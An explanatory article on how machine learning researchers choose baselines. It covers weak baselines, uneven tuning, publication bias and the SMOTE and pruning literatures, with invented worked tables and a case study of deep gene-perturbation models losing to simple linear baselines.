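# Choosing baselines for new machine learning methods

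## What a baseline is and what the comparison has to show

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simple method whose score serves as the reference point for a new method. A score means little on its own. A program that labels 90% of photographs correctly may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the photographs are to label and how well other programs do on them. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives a typical example, in which logistic regression is the baseline for a deep neural network. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs once and turns the sum into a probability, while a deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation.

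The people who propose a new method usually also choose, set up and run the baselines. Weak comparisons are common. In graph learning, where the data are networks such as molecules, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of papers reported at least one baseline score well below a value already on record.

### How a methods paper makes its case

Researchers compare a new method with a baseline on a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and measure for scoring methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts as a problem to learn, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a measure, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The program has to name the digit in each image, and its score is its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right.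 Current methods reach about 99.87%, so a better method has little room to score higher on MNIST.

Authors train the new method on the training set, run it on the test set and average the results. They use this average to estimate how the method would do on all future examples of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that this works only if the test examples played no part in building the method, came independently from one source, and are numerous enough.

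The scores then go into a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark or measure. The new method usually has the last row, and the baselines have the others. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), sampled 103 papers from four large conferences and found an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 measures per paper. The margin is the new method's score minus a baseline's score, and the state of the art is the best score known for a benchmark at a given date. Freiesleben and Zezulka, quoting a colleague, call it the "iron rule" of the field that a new algorithm is accepted largely for beating the state of the art. Under this rule, the value of a score depends on the baselines it is compared with. Some researchers dislike the rule. *Position* (2026), for example, argues for putting ideas at the centre of the field and objects to judging work by small gains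 on a ranking.

The comparison also matters more than the score because it is more likely to hold on other datasets, and a faulty baseline spoils it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, bases its case for benchmarks on rankings. On image benchmarks, the order of methods carried over well from one dataset to another, but the accuracies did not. The order is less stable for large language models on benchmarks that combine many tasks.

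A table of scores leaves out most of the choices behind each number. The evaluation protocol is the set of rules for obtaining a score. It covers the data split, the measure, the number of runs and, for a language model, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings, which control how random its choice of words is. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, mentions the number of trees in a random forest, a method that combines the answers of many decision trees. Tuning is the search for good settings, and the tuning budget is the number of settings tried for a method, or the computing time spent trying them.

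Scores also depend on chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as a network's starting values, and different seeds give different scores. Even the same seed may not reproduce a score exactly, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order each time (Krishnamachari, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026).

### The kinds of baseline and the question each answers

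A trivial predictor is a rule that learns almost nothing, such as always giving the most common answer or always predicting the average. Beating one shows that a new method has learned something, but supports no larger claim. The comparison matters most on lopsided data. If 95 of every 100 card payments are honest, a program that calls every payment honest is 95% accurate but catches no fraud. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) says that a standard baseline of this kind should be general, simple and informative, where "informative" means that a reader can tell whether a new method ought to beat it.

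A simple baseline tests whether a method needs its complexity. It learns from the data, as a linear model does, but is much simpler than the proposed method. If it scores about as well, the added complexity has no benefit on that benchmark and makes training longer and the program harder to understand. Sometimes the simplest baseline is to skip the proposed step. Feature selection methods, for example, pick out the useful columns of a dataset before training, so *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) treats a model that keeps every column as an essential baseline.

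To claim that the field has advanced, authors have to compare their method with the strongest published one. Krishnamachari advises choosing the strongest reasonable alternative over the easiest one. This comparison goes out of date quickly as better methods are published. On some problems, the strongest published method is a linear model that is also the simple baseline, so one comparison serves both purposes.

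An ablation is the new method run with one component removed, to find out which part produced the gain. In an invented example from Google's glossary, a model with ten input features reaches 88% precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct). When the model is retrained without one of those features, precision drops to 55%, so the feature was probably important. Ablations matter because a proposed method usually combines several changes, such as a new network design, a new training objective and extra training images, and the headline score doesn't show how much each one contributed. Researchers often replace a component with a simpler one instead of removing it. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) classed 59% of the ablations they collected as modifications and 41% as removals. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, nearly half of the submissions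 from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned ablations.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticize papers that propose many changes at once without proper ablations, which leaves readers believing that every change was necessary. They also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Ablation cannot replace the outside baselines, because a method can still lose to a linear model even if every one of its components helps.

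Outside research, where people are deciding whether to switch to a new method, the useful comparison is with what they use now. For the equations that describe moving air and water, that is a numerical solver, a program that computes an approximate solution step by step. For checking chip designs, it is random testing. The *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) defends random testing as a baseline because industry uses it most and because it saves researchers from rebuilding each other's methods. But skipping those methods leaves open whether the new one beats other learned ones. In network control, according to Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the strongest baseline may be a hand-written rule or an optimisation program, and beating only random choice and a weak neural network is unconvincing.

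When current practice relies on human experts, the comparison is harder to make. Liao and colleagues cite a test in which five people labelled images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and made errors on between 2.7% and 8.1% of them. A program with a 5% error rate would do better than some of those people and worse than others. The program's task may also differ from the expert's. Lipton and Steinhardt object to the phrase "dermatologist-level" for a program that classifies a fixed kind of image, since a dermatologist has to deal with whatever problems patients bring in.

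Few papers need a strong baseline of every kind. Bista's rule is that the baselines should match the claim. A method designed to avoid unsafe actions should be compared with other safe methods, because causing fewer accidents than a method designed without regard to safety shows little. Krishnamachari notes that many papers claim only to match existing accuracy with fewer resources. Such a paper needs to include the existing method that reaches that accuracy with the fewest resources, which may not be the top-ranked one.

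### An invented table

Suppose a team has built a new method for telling diseased leaves from healthy ones in photographs. The test set has 5,000 photographs, 60% of which show healthy leaves, and the method classifies 90.0% of the photographs correctly. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| Row | Kind of baseline | Accuracy (%) | Margin of the new method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "healthy" | Trivial predictor | 60.0 | +30.0 |
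| Older neural network, default settings | Existing method, untuned | 78.0 | +12.0 |
| Logistic regression on colour counts | Simple baseline | 86.0 | +4.0 |
| Older neural network, tuned | Existing method | 88.0 | +2.0 |
| Best published method, score as published | State of the art | 89.0 | +1.0 |
| Best published method, retuned by the team | State of the art, strong baseline | 90.2 | −0.2 |
| New method without its new layer | Ablation | 89.9 | +0.1 |
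| Plant pathologist, same photographs | Current practice | 93.0 | −3.0 |
| New method | | 90.0 | |

If the team prints only the trivial predictor and the untuned network, the new method looks like a large advance. It wins by 12 points, cutting the error rate from 22% to 10%. If the team instead prints the logistic regression and the best published score, the smallest margin is one point, or 50 of the 5,000 photographs, and the advance looks small. Against the retuned version of the best published method, the new method trails by ten photographs, a gap that another random seed could easily reverse. All three tables would be accurate, and the new method would score 90.0% in each.

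The ablation also shows that the new layer, presumably the idea in the paper's title, adds 0.1 points, so nearly all of the lead over the older network comes from other changes, perhaps more careful training. The pathologist is more accurate than any program in the table. A grower with a million photographs might still switch to a program, since no pathologist could look at them all, but the argument for switching would then be about cost, which the table doesn't include.

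Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, use a formula that puts such rows on one scale. With *M* for a method's score,

$$\text{baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the baseline does no better than the trivial predictor, and a value of 1 means that it matches the new method. The logistic regression in the table scores (86 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.87, so a weighted sum of a few colour counts achieves 87% of the new method's gain over a constant answer. The untuned network has 78% accuracy but scores only 0.60, which makes it a weak baseline.

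Real authors have the same freedom as the invented team. They typically choose the methods they compare against and rescore those methods themselves, and they can choose which benchmarks to report (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

### Four ways a baseline can be weak

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, call a comparison fair when it neither overestimates nor underestimates either method. A weak baseline scores below what existing methods can reach because someone chose, tuned, ran or measured it badly. A baseline is strong when researchers chose, tuned and measured it at least as carefully as the new method. A low score alone does not make a baseline weak. The logistic regression, at 86%, is a good simple baseline and becomes weak only if the team presents it as the best that existing methods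 can do.

Different causes of a weak baseline need different fixes. The causes appear below roughly in the order a researcher encounters them, and the later sections follow the same order.

- A baseline is badly chosen when a better existing method was available for the same question. The older network is badly chosen as a stand-in for the state of the art, however well the team runs it. The repair is another row in the table.
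- Bad tuning means the right method with the wrong settings. The older network gains ten points in the invented table when someone searches for good hyperparameters, five times its remaining distance from the new method. A reader cannot see this fault in the table, only in the paper's account of the tuning budget, if it has one.
- Conditions are unequal when one method gets more data, larger images, more computing time or an easier target. McGreivy and Hakim describe a version that concerns speed. A numerical solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so timing a very accurate solver against a rougher learned program flatters the program. By that reasoning a solver could turn out to be many times faster than itself.
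- A baseline is badly measured when its score is a poor reading of what it can do, because of a single unlucky seed, a different test split or a different version of the measure. Liao and colleagues report that unstated settings can shift BLEU, a common score for machine translation, by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset the first and second places were 0.14 points apart.

One score can have several of these problems at once. A score copied from an old paper may come from default settings, a smaller training set and a single run, but it looks like any other entry in the table.

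## How authors choose baselines and why the choice favours the new method

Authors usually start with the baselines in the last similar paper, add methods whose code they can download, and then add whatever the reviewers ask for. Most of the evidence for this is indirect and comes from published tables and from researchers describing the habits of their own fields.

### Where the list comes from

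*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) describes how researchers in natural language processing openly copy the results table from the state-of-the-art paper and add rows for their own model. This has the advantage of keeping the leading method in the table from one paper to the next. In document search, Lin's own field, authors commonly choose the comparisons themselves and often ignore better published results.

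Copying also passes on omissions, as the literature on SMOTE shows. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) is a 2002 method for data in which one class is rare, such as fraudulent payments. It adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training set, using the rule

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

where $x_i$ is a real example of the rare class, $x_j$ is one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and $\lambda$ is a random number. The new point therefore lies somewhere on the line between two real ones. Many later methods change some part of this rule, and Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, checked how their authors tested them. Only 7 of 15 papers from before 2010 compared their method with SMOTE, but 23 of 25 papers since 2021 did. Over the same period, the share of studies that included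 a run with no rebalancing at all fell from 86% to 54%. One baseline became almost compulsory while a more basic one dropped out of many tables.

Authors also choose other parts of the comparison for their familiarity. To test a rebalancing method, they train an ordinary classifier on the rebalanced data. Of the 49 studies that gave a reason for their choice of classifier, 22 chose it because it was widely used or well known, and only four because it was sensitive to imbalance, the problem that rebalancing is meant to fix.

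Available software narrows the list further. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* tells authors to compare a new method with the best existing ones, but acknowledges that recent methods do not always come as usable public programs. In the SMOTE literature, even the choice of decision tree depended on the software. The older toolkits Weka and KEEL use C4.5 by default, while the main Python library offers CART. As researchers moved to Python, C4.5 fell from 64% of studies to 21% and CART rose from 7% to 50%.

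Authors also add baselines when reviewers ask for them. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist of reviewers' habits for steering an automated reviewer, with an item on whether the baselines are weak, badly tuned or missing a leading method. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes another automated reviewer and presents its demands for specific, named baselines as one of its strengths. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), the instructions for judging whether a criticism was correct use a missing baseline as a stock example. If the authors reply that they have added it, the criticism counts as correct. These examples suggest that the request is routine, but they don't show how often reviewers make it. Adding the baseline doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the authors have to run it late, after they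 have finished work on their own method.

### Surveys of whole literatures

In some fields, papers share so few baselines that nobody can rank the methods. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) found this problem in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, when they tried to identify the best way to prune a neural network. Pruning removes connections from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, and researchers then usually train the network a little more to recover lost accuracy. Blalock and colleagues collected 81 papers, partly by following each paper's comparisons to other papers.

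More than a quarter of the 81 pruning papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Dozens of methods never appeared in any later comparison. The papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network design, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Blalock recalled in JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* that after fifty papers, "it wasn't obvious what the state of the art even was."

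The missing comparisons also hid the fact that some methods repeated older ones. One of the best-known modern pruning methods, which removes the connections with the smallest weights, was introduced in 1989 and reintroduced in 2015. Blalock and colleagues attribute the missing comparisons mostly to a lack of shared datasets and measures, which made it hard for even the most committed authors to compare with more than a few methods. Three years later, in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) were still trying to settle what counts as a fair comparison in pruning. They also found several papers with badly chosen hyperparameters and could see no clear reason for those choices.

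When authors publish comparisons, the new method nearly always does well. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) reviewed the 2010–2012 issues of seven journals and found 55 articles that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method. About a third of the 43 reported that the new method was generally more accurate, a third that it was about as accurate but better in some other way, such as speed, and a third that it was simply comparable. None reported that it performed worse. The other 12 articles compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

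The SMOTE review gives the most lopsided count. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 ranked it best overall, although 41 of those mentioned some exception. Intharah and colleagues point out that a claim made by 68 of 69 studies cannot help anyone choose between the methods. The remaining study, a 2025 preprint by Yadav and Vijay, was also the only one whose authors registered their protocol before running the experiment. They found their new method no better than three simple alternatives: doing nothing, duplicating random examples of the rare class, and class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more during training.

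One study is little evidence that registration led to that result. Yadav and Vijay's study was also the only one of the 71 with experiments to include plain class weighting as a baseline. The registered plan may have kept them from dropping an awkward result, or perhaps any author who had included class weighting would have found the same thing.

Individual scores favour new methods less consistently than the papers' conclusions do. In 29 papers, Intharah and colleagues could compare the new method's score with plain SMOTE's on the same dataset and measure. The new method won 1,102 of these comparisons, lost 293 and tied 100, a win rate of 79.0% excluding ties. The results varied by measure. On AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks rare cases above common ones, the new methods won 307 to 62. On precision, they won only 62 to 47. On specificity, the share of common cases that the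 classifier labels correctly, SMOTE won six times out of seven. Few papers reported specificity, so readers rarely saw the measure on which the new methods did worst.

These counts have two limitations. Intharah and colleagues chose their 76 papers by hand and favoured influential ones, so the counts describe well-known SMOTE papers better than the thousands of others. AI agents extracted most of the data, under the researchers' written rules and checks.

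*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* uses a meta-analysis to examine whether the size of a comparison affects the result. It covers 28 hand-picked studies from 1994 to 2025 on filters, one of the three main types of feature selection method. It measures win rate as the percentage of datasets on which the new method beats every baseline in the paper.

| Period | Datasets per study | Baselines per study | Mean win rate (%) |
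|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100.0 |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7 |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| All | 7.8 | 4.6 | 78.0 |

The win rate fell as authors used more datasets and more baselines. A regression on the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods in each study accounts for 33% of the variation in win rates ($R^2 = 0.33$), but it is fragile because it fits three variables to only the 25 studies that have a win rate. Small comparisons may well flatter new methods, but part of the drop is arithmetic. A method that is only as good as its baselines would come first on about one dataset in four against three baselines, and on about one in nine against eight. By that standard, a win rate of 68.5% against nearly eight baselines is a stronger result than 100% against two or three. Another reason for the decline, according to the meta-analysis, is that existing methods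 are harder to improve on in a mature field.

Only six of the 28 studies in the meta-analysis compared the new method with a baseline that keeps every column. In those six, the new methods beat this baseline on an average of 73.6% of datasets. That figure is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis's conclusion that most new methods cannot beat the full set of columns. A firmer conclusion is that the other 22 studies gave readers no way to check whether selecting columns had helped.

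### Why authors favour their own method

Authors run both the new method and the baselines, but they know their own method better, have usually spent months improving it, and need it to win. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka et al., 2021) describes how this can bias results unintentionally. Authors look for a bug when their own method gives a strangely bad result, but tend to accept such a result from a baseline. They may also try several versions of their own method and report the one that scored best, perhaps by luck.

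Authors can put far more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline. In one paper in the SMOTE review, the authors picked the best of 294 configurations of their own method but tried only two for SMOTE. Lin thinks that uneven tuning was the main reason for the weak baselines in document search. Careful work on a baseline can only shrink the authors' margin, so they have little reason to do it. Lin attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept results one hoped for, and explicitly does not accuse anyone of misconduct. The incentives were different in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, where teams also gained by improving old methods.

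Publishing habits add to the pressure. Researchers in document search heard a version of this complaint in 2009, and two papers brought it to the whole field in 2018. Sculley and colleagues, whom Lin quotes, objected to a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins" and argued that experimental care had not kept up with the pace of new results. Lipton and Steinhardt added that reviewers highly value technical novelty. Much real progress comes from better tuning, cleaner data or applying an old method to a new task. Finding that a ten-year-old method wins once it is tuned, for example, is useful but gives a researcher no new method to name. Authors who made their gains in these ways therefore have a reason to credit them to a new network design.

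Such a researcher may also have trouble publishing. Boulesteix and colleagues complain that many journals give little consideration to papers that only compare existing methods. They compare this to medicine, where it would be unthinkable to publish small early trials of new drugs but refuse the large trials that follow.

Reviewers also expect the new method to win. According to Lin, a win is nearly required for a paper at a leading document-search conference. The reviewers' checklist in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* includes both strong baselines and clear improvement on the state of the art. Strengthening a baseline helps an author meet the first criterion but makes the second harder to meet. Reviewers can also check a win more easily than the strength of a baseline, because the results table shows the scores but not the tuning.

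Reviewers have less and less time for each paper. Between 2017 and 2025, submissions rose from 1,676 to 12,107 at ICML and from 3,240 to 21,575 at NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, according to *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*. The number of experienced reviewers did not keep up, so the conferences turned to graduate students and even undergraduates. Hurried reviewers may give more weight to gains that are easy to quantify. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are also more likely to demand a novel design. They add that a reviewer who spots flaws in a paper with strong results may accept it anyway, because the authors can send it unchanged to the next conference, where reviewers may miss the flaws.

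Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation, and it partly still is. Surveys can show that nearly every published method beats its baselines, and reviewers' checklists can show that reviewers want it to, but neither shows how many authors would have chosen different baselines under different rules. The SMOTE review offers some suggestive evidence on this. The share of studies without a significance test fell from 64% to 17% after a widely read guide explained the tests, a popular toolkit included them and reviewers came to expect them. The choice of baselines and settings, which had no such support, did not improve over the same years.

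One argument for leaving the incentives alone, which several readers made to Lipton and Steinhardt, is that a fast, careless literature might make quicker progress than a slow, careful one. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning for images combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. But its results were so large, and its experiments so expensive, that delaying publication to run ablations may not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accept the point but reply that better practice often takes only a few extra days of experiments. The argument is also much weaker for a paper that beats its baseline by half a point, because its entire claim depends on that baseline.

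### Deliberate choice, honest error and publication bias

A win rate near 100% has several possible causes. Some authors may knowingly leave out a baseline that would beat them. Others may make an honest mistake, such as running old code with the wrong settings or missing a better method in a neighbouring field. Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes rather than failures, produces the same pattern even when no baseline is weak.

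A high win rate among published methods is weak evidence, on its own, that their baselines were poor. Suppose that 100 teams each develop a method exactly as good as a strong baseline. Chance decides the comparisons, so about 50 teams see their method win. If only those teams write papers, every published paper reports a win, even though every baseline is strong. Real teams understandably behave much like this, since few people want to write or read about a method that did not work.

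Buchka and colleagues checked whether new methods do as well when other researchers test them. They studied methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later paper by researchers who had invented neither. The newer methods won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced them, but 64.3% of 77 comparisons against the same older methods in the later papers. Because the pairs stayed the same, general progress in the field cannot explain the drop.

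Buchka and colleagues attribute the gap between 94.7% and 64.3% to optimism, and the gap between 64.3% and 50% to real progress. Both readings are reasonable but need some caution, because the study is small and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. More importantly, we can't tell from the drop what kind of optimism caused it. The 50 papers in the invented example would also show a drop, from 100% to about 50%, because the winning methods won the first time by luck.

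Intharah and colleagues tested more directly for one form of rigging, in which authors alter or generate datasets to help their own methods win. New methods won 75.3% of the decided comparisons on such datasets and 80.1% on original ones, whereas rigging might be expected to produce more wins on the altered or generated data. The analysis was exploratory and didn't examine how authors chose their baselines, but it counts against the explanation that authors deliberately rig their experiments.

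In the SMOTE papers, a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. Steady improvement would produce the same pattern, but the gains would also accumulate, and they hardly have. In 2019, György Kovács ran 85 such methods on 104 datasets under one protocol. For each of four classifiers, the best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUC, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the dozens of reported wins must therefore have come from luck, selection or the way authors set up the comparison, although Kovács's results don't show how much each contributed.

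Intent is the hardest part to establish from published papers, because authors can always give a reason for leaving a method out, such as that its code would not run, it was designed for other data, or it was too slow. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* concedes that, for this reason, such choices cannot clearly be called unethical. It is easier to determine whether a baseline was weak than why it was used, but this requires examining the baseline itself. McGreivy and Hakim did so for programs that solve the equations of fluids and similar systems, and judged that the baseline was weak in 79% of the comparisons that the new method won.

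## Starting with the simplest method that could work

Before running anyone else's code, researchers with a new method can write a much simpler one and test how well it performs. A simple baseline often runs in minutes, and its few hyperparameters leave little room for the uneven tuning that spoils other comparisons. It can also be surprisingly hard to beat. Simple recommender programs have outscored neural ones, and in cell biology, adding two measurements and subtracting a third predicted the effect of altering two genes better than seven deep learning models did.

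### Building a simple baseline

The first step is to write down the claim, because it determines what information the baseline may use. Suppose the claim is that a program can predict how a cell will respond when an experimenter switches off a gene, even if nobody switched off that gene in the training data. A good baseline for this claim uses the same training data but ignores which gene the experimenter chose. If the program can't beat that baseline, there is no evidence that it has learned anything about the gene.

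The simplest baselines predict either that nothing will change or that the outcome will be the average in the training data. Both are worth running, since either can be the stronger one. For outcomes that are categories, such as whether a gene becomes more or less active, *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen) used a majority vote for each gene. This was 62% to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data, apparently because curation had made the benchmarks easy.

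The next step is to add a fact well known in the field. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, started from the average measurements of all the altered cells in the training data. A cell should make almost none of a gene's product when an experiment switches that gene off, so they set the target gene's entry to zero and left the rest of the average alone. For experiments that boost a gene, they doubled its entry. This edited average outperformed the two leading deep learning models they tested.

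Authors can find out where a complex method's advantage comes from by adding pieces to a simple baseline until it matches the complex method. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* for scGen, a neural network that predicts how one type of cell will respond to a treatment from the responses of other types. Their first baseline adds the other types' average change to the untreated cells. On immune cells treated with interferon, a signalling protein, it scored 0.810 out of 1 on the 100 genes that responded most. They then multiplied the change for each cell type by a single number estimated from the untreated cells. This raised the score to 0.872, level with scGen, so one number per cell type accounted for the network's whole advantage on this measure.

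At least one baseline should have a different basic design from the new method. Methods that share a design often share a weakness, which comparing them with each other cannot reveal. The best of five neural networks looks like an advance even if simple arithmetic is more accurate than all five. *MRFlow* (2026), which introduces a neural network for predicting cell responses, gives this reason for using averages, a simple regression and published deep models as baselines. Every baseline got the same data split, measurements and scoring.

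### Predicting how cells respond to altered genes

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so counting the RNA molecules from each gene gives a profile of the cell's activity. Researchers can use CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, to switch a gene off or turn it up in many cells and then measure their profiles. They call this change a perturbation. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so there are about 200 million possible pairs to perturb, far too many to test in a laboratory. A program that reliably predicted the results could help researchers choose which experiments to run.

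Several teams have built foundation models of cells, which are large neural networks trained on millions of profiles and then adapted to particular tasks. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of them: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. It also tested two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to turn these models' output into predicted profiles.

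The first test used cells in which experimenters had turned up two genes at once. One baseline predicts no change from control cells, which had no gene altered. The other adds up the separate effects of the two genes:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{no change}} = y_{\text{control}}, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{additive}} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{control}}$$

Here $y_A$ is the average log-scale profile after turning up gene A alone, and $y_B$ is the same for gene B. Neither baseline uses data on pairs. The following invented numbers show the calculation for three measured genes.

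| Profile | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control cells, also the "no change" prediction | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| A alone | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | |
| B alone | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | |
| Additive prediction | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| A deep model's prediction | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Measured, A and B together | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.4 | |

The error is the distance between the predicted and measured profiles. For the additive prediction, that is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.51$. The hypothetical deep model has learned something, because it predicts better than "no change", but the additive prediction is more accurate.

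The real dataset covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then measured the error on the other 62 pairs over the 1,000 most active genes. They repeated this with five random splits. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes and for Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and measured changes from control cells.

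The additive baseline can never predict an interaction, where the joint effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, and interactions are a large part of why researchers study pairs. The researchers therefore tested separately whether the models could find the 5,035 interactions they had identified in the data. None of the models did better than the "no change" baseline, which in effect predicts an interaction wherever the additive baseline predicts a large change. The deep models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were seldom correct when they did.

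The second test used single genes that were absent from the training perturbations. The additive baseline cannot make a prediction here, so the researchers fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{Y} = G W P^{\top} + b$$

In this formula, $b$ holds each measured gene's average over the training perturbations. Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of $P$ does the same for a perturbed gene. Fitting the model means finding the 10 × 10 matrix $W$ that brings the predictions closest to the training profiles. If each gene had one number instead of ten, with 0.5 for the measured gene, −0.4 for the perturbed gene and $W = 2$, the model would predict a change of 0.5 × 2 × (−0.4) = −0.4 from the measured gene's average. An average of 3.0 would give a prediction of 2.6. If $W$ is zero, the model always predicts the average, which the researchers also used as a baseline.

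On three datasets, no deep model consistently beat either the linear model or the average. When the linear model used the gene representations that scGPT and GEARS had learned, it did as well as or better than those models did with their own prediction steps, so the extra complexity of those steps had no benefit. The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model whose representations of the perturbed genes came from a separate perturbation dataset, which for two of the three test datasets covered a different cell line. Pretraining on perturbation data therefore helped, while pretraining on millions of ordinary cell profiles helped little.

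The papers that introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had reported better results, partly because their baselines were easy to beat. They compared the new models with GEARS, CPA and a linear model. CPA was not designed to handle unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's comparison was apparently set up so that it predicted no change for any gene outside its training data. A baseline can be weak even if it is simple and comes from a different family of methods.

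Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could have made the opposite mistake by running the deep models badly, so they asked the models' authors to review their code. CPA's authors sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. They also gave UCE some measured values from the test data, which could only have helped it. But they mostly used default settings, limited training to three days, and tested only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

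### Measures that reward the average

The main reply to these results is that the measures were flawed. Many perturbations change cells in similar ways, for example because damaged cells stop dividing. A rule that predicts only this shared change can score well without distinguishing one gene from another.

In an invented example with four measured genes, the genes change by an average of 2, −2, 1 and −1 from their levels in control cells across all perturbations. One particular perturbation changes them by 2.5, −2, 0.5 and −1, and a deep model predicts changes of 3, −1, 0 and −2 for it.

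| Measure | Predicting the average | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Correlation of changes from control cells | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of changes from the average perturbed cell | no score | 0.71 |

The average wins on the first two measures. The third removes the shared change first, which leaves measured effects of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. The deep model predicts 1, 1, −1 and −1, which is exaggerated but partly right. The average predicts four zeros, which can't correlate with anything because they don't vary. The predictions are the same in every row, so which method wins depends on the measure.

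Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found this pattern in real data. When methods were scored by how well their predicted changes from control cells correlated with the real changes, predicting the average beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten datasets. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells but 25% of control cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, probably because damaged cells had stopped there. Experimenters also often choose genes with related functions, which makes the responses more alike. *Systema* proposes measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead, as in the last row of the table. The deep models still predicted poorly for unseen genes on this measure, although some partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

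A second problem is dilution. Most perturbations change only a small share of a cell's genes, so an error that counts all genes equally mostly reflects genes that did nothing. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, weighted the error instead:

$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \hat{\mu}_i)^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\hat{\mu}_i$ are the measured and predicted levels of gene $i$. The weight $w_i$ is large for genes that distinguish this perturbation from the others. The researchers also added a ceiling by splitting the cells that had received the same perturbation into two random halves and using one half to predict the other. A model that matches this score has errors no larger than the noise in the experiment.

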